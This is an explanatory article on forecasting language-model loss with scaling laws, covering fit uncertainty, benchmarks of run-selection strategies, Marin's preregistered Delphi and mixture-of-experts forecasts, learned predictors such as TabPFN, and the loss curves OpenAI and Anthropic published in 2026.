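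They then used four published sets of runs and the full Chinchilla law.

| Runs | Number used | Largest compute | 300 times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DCLM web text | 149 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

For each set, they ran the usual fit from 3,125 starting points and recorded its error. They then looked for laws that fit the runs at least as well but gave the highest or lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute these laws predicted for the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

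Several assumptions make these ranges wide. The first is that a law counts as an equally good fit if it fits at least as well as the one the usual search returned. That law was 2 to 180 percent worse than the best possible fit, depending on the data. With about 130 runs and independent errors, a standard statistical test would reject a law whose squared error is more than roughly 10 percent above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a different error measure, so this is only a rough guide, but where the search result was closer to 180 percent worse, their ranges probably include laws that the data rule out. Starting the search from more points generally made the ranges narrower.

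The disagreement also looks larger in compute than in loss because the loss curve is so flat at that scale. Under Besiroglu's refit, at around 10^24 operations, increasing compute 14-fold lowers the loss by only about 0.05 nats, and a 146-fold increase lowers it by about 0.08. Laws whose predicted losses differ by only a few percent can therefore give vastly different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

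The true ranges could also be wider for other reasons. The ranges for the published runs come from an ordinary local search, which may have missed more extreme laws, because a certified search for five constants took too much computing time at such small tolerances. The analysis also considers only additive laws and treats each measured loss as exact, although nearly every one comes from a single run. The Delphi developers trained models at up to 300 times the compute of these 81 runs, so their forecasts can be compared with real losses.

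### Comparing strategies for choosing runs

Testing a strategy for choosing runs normally requires training new models for each attempt. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) replaces most of that training with a statistical model that predicts the loss of any requested run. The statistical model is based on 4,524 checkpoints of language models with 16 million to 1 billion parameters and 8,024 checkpoints of models that match images to text, with 2 million to 357 million parameters. Simulating a hundred language-model runs takes 17 seconds on a processor, while training them would take about 3,500 GPU hours.

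The benchmark compares four strategies for choosing training runs. Two choose runs as Hoffmann's envelope and isoFLOP methods do. The third, CARBS, uses the results so far to pick the next run, favoring runs likely to reach a low loss for the compute they use. The fourth picks runs at random. The benchmark restricts each strategy to runs below a compute limit, then tests how well the resulting law predicts the best loss and model size at 20 times that limit.

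No combination of strategy and formula was best at everything. CARBS found low losses quickly, but its runs clustered in a small region, and random search eventually found lower losses. The clustering also led to poor forecasts of the best model size. Concentrating on promising settings makes sense when the goal is to find a good model quickly, but fitting a scaling law also requires runs with high loss.

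The Chinchilla formula generally predicted the loss better than a simple power law in compute. The most accurate way to predict the best model size was to find the best size at several budgets with one of Hoffmann's two strategies and fit a power law to the results. The Chinchilla formula was less reliable for predicting the best size because that size depends on the ratio of A to B, which can remain uncertain even when the runs determine the loss well. The formula failed on the image-text models because C = 6ND is not a valid estimate of compute for networks with separate parts for images and text.

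These rankings are provisional. The statistical model's predictions of language-model loss are typically off by 0.27, far more than the difference in loss between two sensible ways of splitting compute. The model's data include many combinations of learning rate and other settings, so the error may be smaller among well-tuned runs. *ScAn-Bench* also covers only a 20-fold extrapolation, and its largest language-model runs used about 3 × 10^20 operations.

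### What a sweep needs to support a forecast

The runs needed depend on how the fitted law will be used. If a developer will use k = 20 tokens per parameter at every scale, a series of models at that ratio is enough to fit the floor, one exponent and the combined coefficient A + B/k^α. Using five or more model sizes makes the fit less sensitive to one unusual run. The developer should publish the combined coefficient rather than separate values for A and B.

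Comparing ratios requires a wide spread of them. For a fixed number of runs, Kricheli and colleagues recommend placing half at each of two distant ratios, with model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis. This is efficient if the additive law is true, but runs at only two ratios are unlikely to reveal that it is false, so some runs at intermediate ratios are worthwhile. The L-shaped grid of Videau and colleagues also reaches extreme ratios with little compute, and a few runs between its arms would test the formula where the grid has no data.

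Forecasting the best model size requires runs on both sides of the loss minimum at every budget. Since the minimum is unknown beforehand, a team can start with the smallest budget and use each result to center the next grid of model sizes. If the lowest loss falls at the edge of a grid, the team should add sizes beyond that edge before fitting.

Repeating a few settings with different random seeds measures the noise in test loss, but most published sweeps lack this measurement. With it, a researcher can keep every law whose errors are compatible with the noise and report the range of predictions those laws make. Any cutoff for an acceptable fit is arbitrary without a noise estimate, as it was for the 14-fold to 146-fold ranges.

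The largest runs should be left out of the first fit so that they can test its predictions. If a sweep extends to 10^21 operations and the planned model will use 10^23, the forecast is a 100-fold extrapolation. Fitting only the runs up to 10^19 and predicting those at 10^21 is also a 100-fold extrapolation, and its result can be checked. If the prediction fails, the forecast for the planned model has little support. Even if it succeeds, the curve could still bend between 10^21 and 10^23, and only a larger run can rule that out.

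## Forecasts checked against larger runs

Forecasting a larger run tests the formula, the fitting method and the training recipe together, since a mistake in any of them can spoil the prediction. The test is stricter when the forecaster makes the prediction before the large run begins, because a researcher who withholds existing runs can try several formulas and report the one that worked best. The grid studies tested their formulas on withheld runs. One of these studies, Skaling, had an average error on the farthest runs of 0.7 percent on one grid and 2.3 percent on the other.

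### GPT-4 and over-trained models

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known early forecast. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which was kept out of the training data. The prediction and the result almost coincide on the published chart, but the report doesn't give a percentage error or disclose the model's size, data or compute. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results, but it published the forecast only with the outcome, so outsiders can't check the timing.

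Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, published their runs as well. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, withheld two large ones, and predicted their losses from experiments with 1/300 of the compute. One of the two had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 per parameter. The predictions were not made before the large runs.

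Their formula is the Chinchilla law with equal exponents for N and D. Writing k for D/N and substituting C = 6ND gives

L − E = (A × k^(α/2) + B × k^(−α/2)) × (C/6)^(−α/2)

The ratio k affects only the first factor. Over-trained models therefore improve with compute at the same rate as compute-optimal ones, and a developer can use small models to measure the effect of k. If the exponents for N and D differ, the rate changes with k, and measurements on small models become a less accurate guide to larger ones.

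### Delphi

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registers its forecasts before its large runs. In 2026, Will Held and the Marin community released Delphi, a set of models built to test such a forecast. Delphi includes 81 smaller runs on isoFLOP curves, with nominal budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations. The fit excluded seven larger runs: three random seeds at 10^21 operations, three at 10^22 and one run at 10^23. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens.

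The team wrote a rule that sets the full training configuration for any compute budget. The optimizer keeps the size of each weight matrix constant, so there is no weight decay to tune. The learning-rate rule includes the factor (2.5 billion/D)^0.3, where D is the number of training tokens, so the rate halves when D rises tenfold. In every run, the learning rate rises over the first 10 percent of training and falls to zero over the last 20 percent. The team then fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

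Marin later trained two mixture-of-experts models with similar compute. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that both finished within 1 percent of their target loss.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Compute | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, largest | 25 billion | 600 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | Within 0.2% |
| 129-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | Within 1% |
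| 67-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Within 1% |

Marin preregistered a loss of 2.252 for the 129-billion-parameter model, and Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the run achieved a lower loss. Although a lower loss is better, the difference still counts as a forecast error.

These errors are small compared with the typical 4 percent that Choshen and colleagues found for public model families, but the loss curve is also very flat at this scale. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, lowering a loss of 2.252 by 1 percent, or about 0.023 nats, takes about 80 percent more compute near 10^23 operations. An error of 0.2 percent, or about 0.005 nats, corresponds to about 14 percent more compute. The conversion is rough because that law describes different text, but it shows that a forecast within 1 percent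 can still considerably misjudge the value of a recipe change. Delphi has only one run at 10^23 operations, so nobody can tell how much luck contributed to the 0.2 percent error.

### A learned predictor

*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the seven larger Delphi runs to compare several ways of forecasting loss. Every method except the last in the table learned from the 81 smaller runs.

| Method | Average error on the seven runs, nats |
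|---|---|
| TabPFN, correcting a Chinchilla fit | 0.0093 |
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.0182 |
| TabPFN, predicting the loss directly | 0.053 |
| XGBoost, a combination of decision trees | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla law alone | 0.149 |
| Language model fine-tuned on other training runs | 0.204 |

TabPFN is a transformer trained on artificial tables to predict missing values. To forecast a new run's loss, the user supplies a table with one row for each past run, listing settings such as model size, tokens and learning rate, plus the measured loss. The user adds a row for the new run with the loss left blank, and TabPFN fills it in within seconds, without changing its weights. Lee and colleagues' network for extrapolating learning curves works on the same principle.

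Li and Liu got their best result by combining the Chinchilla law with TabPFN. They fitted the law to the 81 runs and subtracted its predictions from the measured losses. They then used TabPFN to predict the remaining difference for each larger run, and added this to the law's prediction. The law captures the general downward trend in loss, and TabPFN learns the law's errors.

TabPFN's lower average doesn't show that it is better at long extrapolations, because six of the seven runs are at the two smaller compute budgets. Its error was 0.005 nats at 10^21 operations, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. If the model card's 0.2 percent refers to the same loss, the team's forecast for the largest run was off by about 0.005 nats, a sixth of TabPFN's error, and its errors on the other six runs averaged about 0.02. The team also made its forecast for the largest run in advance, while Li and Liu tested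 theirs on results that were already public.

Tests on other collections of runs show the same weakness. The next table compares the errors, in nats, of TabPFN and a fitted Chinchilla law, which in some cases has an added term for the learning rate.

| Runs | TabPFN, familiar sizes | Formula, familiar sizes | TabPFN, larger models | Formula, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, varied optimizers | 0.0080 | 0.0285 | 0.0178 | 0.0205 |
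| Step Law | 0.0063 | 0.0234 | 0.0227 | 0.0257 |
| DataDecide, varied training text | 0.0105 | 0.0797 | 0.0178 | 0.1102 |

In the first two rows, TabPFN's error is about 75 percent lower than the formula's for familiar model sizes, but only 12 or 13 percent lower for larger models. Its large advantage in the last row comes mostly from a column naming the text collection, which the formula lacks. Without that column, TabPFN's error on larger models rose to 0.112, about the same as the formula's.

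A learned predictor may be more useful for choosing settings at a scale that developers have already explored. Li and Liu tested this on 3,737 Delphi runs that varied seven optimizer settings. They hid all the results for one combination of width, batch size and number of tokens, then used TabPFN to choose a configuration based on the results for the other combinations. On average, the loss for its choice was 0.0038 nats above the best measured loss, compared with 0.0254 for XGBoost.

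### Why the plain Chinchilla fit missed

Li and Liu do not explain why the Chinchilla law alone missed by 0.149 nats. One possible cause is a badly estimated floor. In an invented example, the true loss has a floor of 1.5 and the fitted curve has a floor of 2.0, but the two agree at both ends of the fitted range.

| Compute | True loss | Fitted curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
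| 3 × 10^19 | 3.09 | 3.07 | −0.02 |
| 3 × 10^20 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 0 |
| 10^21 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 0.02 |
| 10^22 | 2.39 | 2.45 | 0.07 |
| 10^23 | 2.21 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

A mismatch of 0.02 inside the fitted range grows to 0.12 at the largest run. But the average error across all seven runs (three at 10^21, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23) would be only about 0.05. A wrong floor of this kind therefore seems to add too little error to explain the whole forecast miss.

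The formula's errors seem to have followed a pattern even on the smaller runs. TabPFN was given only those runs, yet its correction removed about 94 percent of the average error on the larger ones. It could not have done this if the differences between the formula and the measured losses had been random.

Such a pattern has at least two plausible causes. The 81 runs include very lopsided models, such as one with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 7 billion tokens, and fitting an additive formula to all of them may make it less accurate for the best-proportioned models, especially if model size and data interact. The search for the constants may also have stopped at a poor fit, and Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that even equally good fits to these 81 runs can give widely different forecasts at larger scale. Refitting the same runs with a more thorough search, and then with Skaling's formula,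 would help distinguish the two causes. This requires no new training, because Marin has released the checkpoints and the data behind its figures.

### Forecasting a run in progress

Marin's largest run trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. The run used 18 trillion tokens and about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, 25 times the compute of the largest Delphi run. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, states in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the public forecast came from runs 300 times smaller.

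Marin's official forecast used the formula L = 1.5 + A/C^α, with the floor of 1.5 set in advance. The team fitted the formula to four smaller runs at each stage of training, which gave a predicted loss for every point in the large run. Li and Liu made a competing forecast with TabPFN and finalized it on August 25, 2026. They gave TabPFN the same four runs and the first five measurements from the large run, which covered the first 3.84 percent of its training.

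TabPFN's average error over the next 14 measurements, up to 14.6 percent of training, was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.058 for the official formula. But the official formula had not used any results from the large run. When TabPFN had only the four smaller runs, its error was 0.079, worse than the official formula's, so its advantage came from using the start of the large run.

On the larger Delphi runs, giving TabPFN the results from the first 20 percent of training cut its average error for the rest of the run from 0.058 to 0.025 nats, but improved the forecast in only four of the seven runs.

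TabPFN predicted a final loss of 2.03 for the 535-billion-parameter run, with a 90 percent interval from 1.85 to 2.46. The interval is too wide for this to be much of a test, because its upper limit is above 2.25, the loss the run had already reached by 14.6 percent of training.

Pretraining finished on November 5. By then the team had changed the mixture of training text and increased the length of text that the model processes at once. Open Athena had announced in advance that it would keep improving the model during training, so it called the forecast a lower bound on performance. Making improvements during the run is sensible for building a good model, but it weakens the test of the scaling law, because a final loss below the forecast could be due to an inaccurate formula or to the improvements. A cleaner test would also continue a smaller run with and without the same changes, to measure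 how much they lower the loss.

### From loss to task scores

Developers usually care about loss because they expect it to predict how well a model performs tasks. They can use such predictions to choose between training datasets. *DataDecide* (2025), by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, tested this with 25 text collections, models of up to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. The researchers ranked the collections by the performance of small models and checked the ranking against the 1-billion-parameter models. They picked the better of two collections about 80 percent of the time using models of 150 million parameters. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tested made better choices for the same compute.

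The scaling laws may still have predicted scores well. A developer choosing a dataset needs only the ranking, which is often the same at a small size as at a larger one. Extrapolating a separate curve for each dataset adds fitting errors, which can reverse the ranking of two datasets with close scores.

Scores on downstream tasks are harder to predict, because many do not improve smoothly as loss falls. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases (*Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks*, 2025). They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

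Scores are hard to forecast partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. On a multiple-choice question, a model may raise the probability of the right answer from 5 to 20 percent and still choose a wrong one. Below about 10^21 operations, the Delphi models' accuracy stayed near chance on some tasks while the probability they gave the right answer improved steadily. The Delphi team therefore forecasts scores in two steps. It first extrapolates the probability of the right answer, or the loss on the correct text for tasks such as writing code, and then converts the result to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models.

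Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network of about 20 million parameters to forecast accuracy directly. It receives a model's scores from the first 20 percent of training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text. Its average error over the remaining 80 percent of training was 2.04 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.29 for an S-shaped curve that converts average loss to accuracy. It correctly predicted which of two models would finish with the better score 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent for the curve.

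Hu and colleagues argue that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information, since two models with the same average can be good at different things. Their results partly support this, but their comparison gave the S-shaped curve the true future loss and the network the early task scores. A version of the network that saw early scores and no losses beat the curve on nine of the ten task groups in the detailed results, so most of the improvement over the curve may come from the early scores.

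The network also needs results from part of the run it predicts, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

### Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Large companies rarely publish pretraining losses, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and published OpenAI's internal measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI again used held-out data from its own codebase.

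In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026 onward, seven times as fast. They excluded the newest model, which OpenAI had not released, from the fit. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the measurements as evidence that pretraining is still producing better models.

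The figures support that conclusion for this kind of code, but they do not show whether loss still follows a scaling law, because the chart plots loss against time, not compute. Loss could have fallen faster because OpenAI used more compute and moved further along the same curve, because a better training recipe lowered the whole curve, or because the newer training data contained more code like the test set. Testing the law would require each model's parameters, tokens and compute, along with the loss that OpenAI predicted before training.

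Anthropic replied on December 4 with a similar chart of its own models' loss over time. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) writes that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 study of language-model scaling. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

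The only information about compute came separately. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations each, in many cases far less. This upper limit is too loose to place the models on a scaling curve.

Kaplan's article also gives examples of models whose loss and abilities do not match. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, lists the figures, which use Anthropic's own combined score for a model's abilities:

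| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practice solving problems and receive rewards for good answers. Pretraining loss does not measure this stage, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted the gap.
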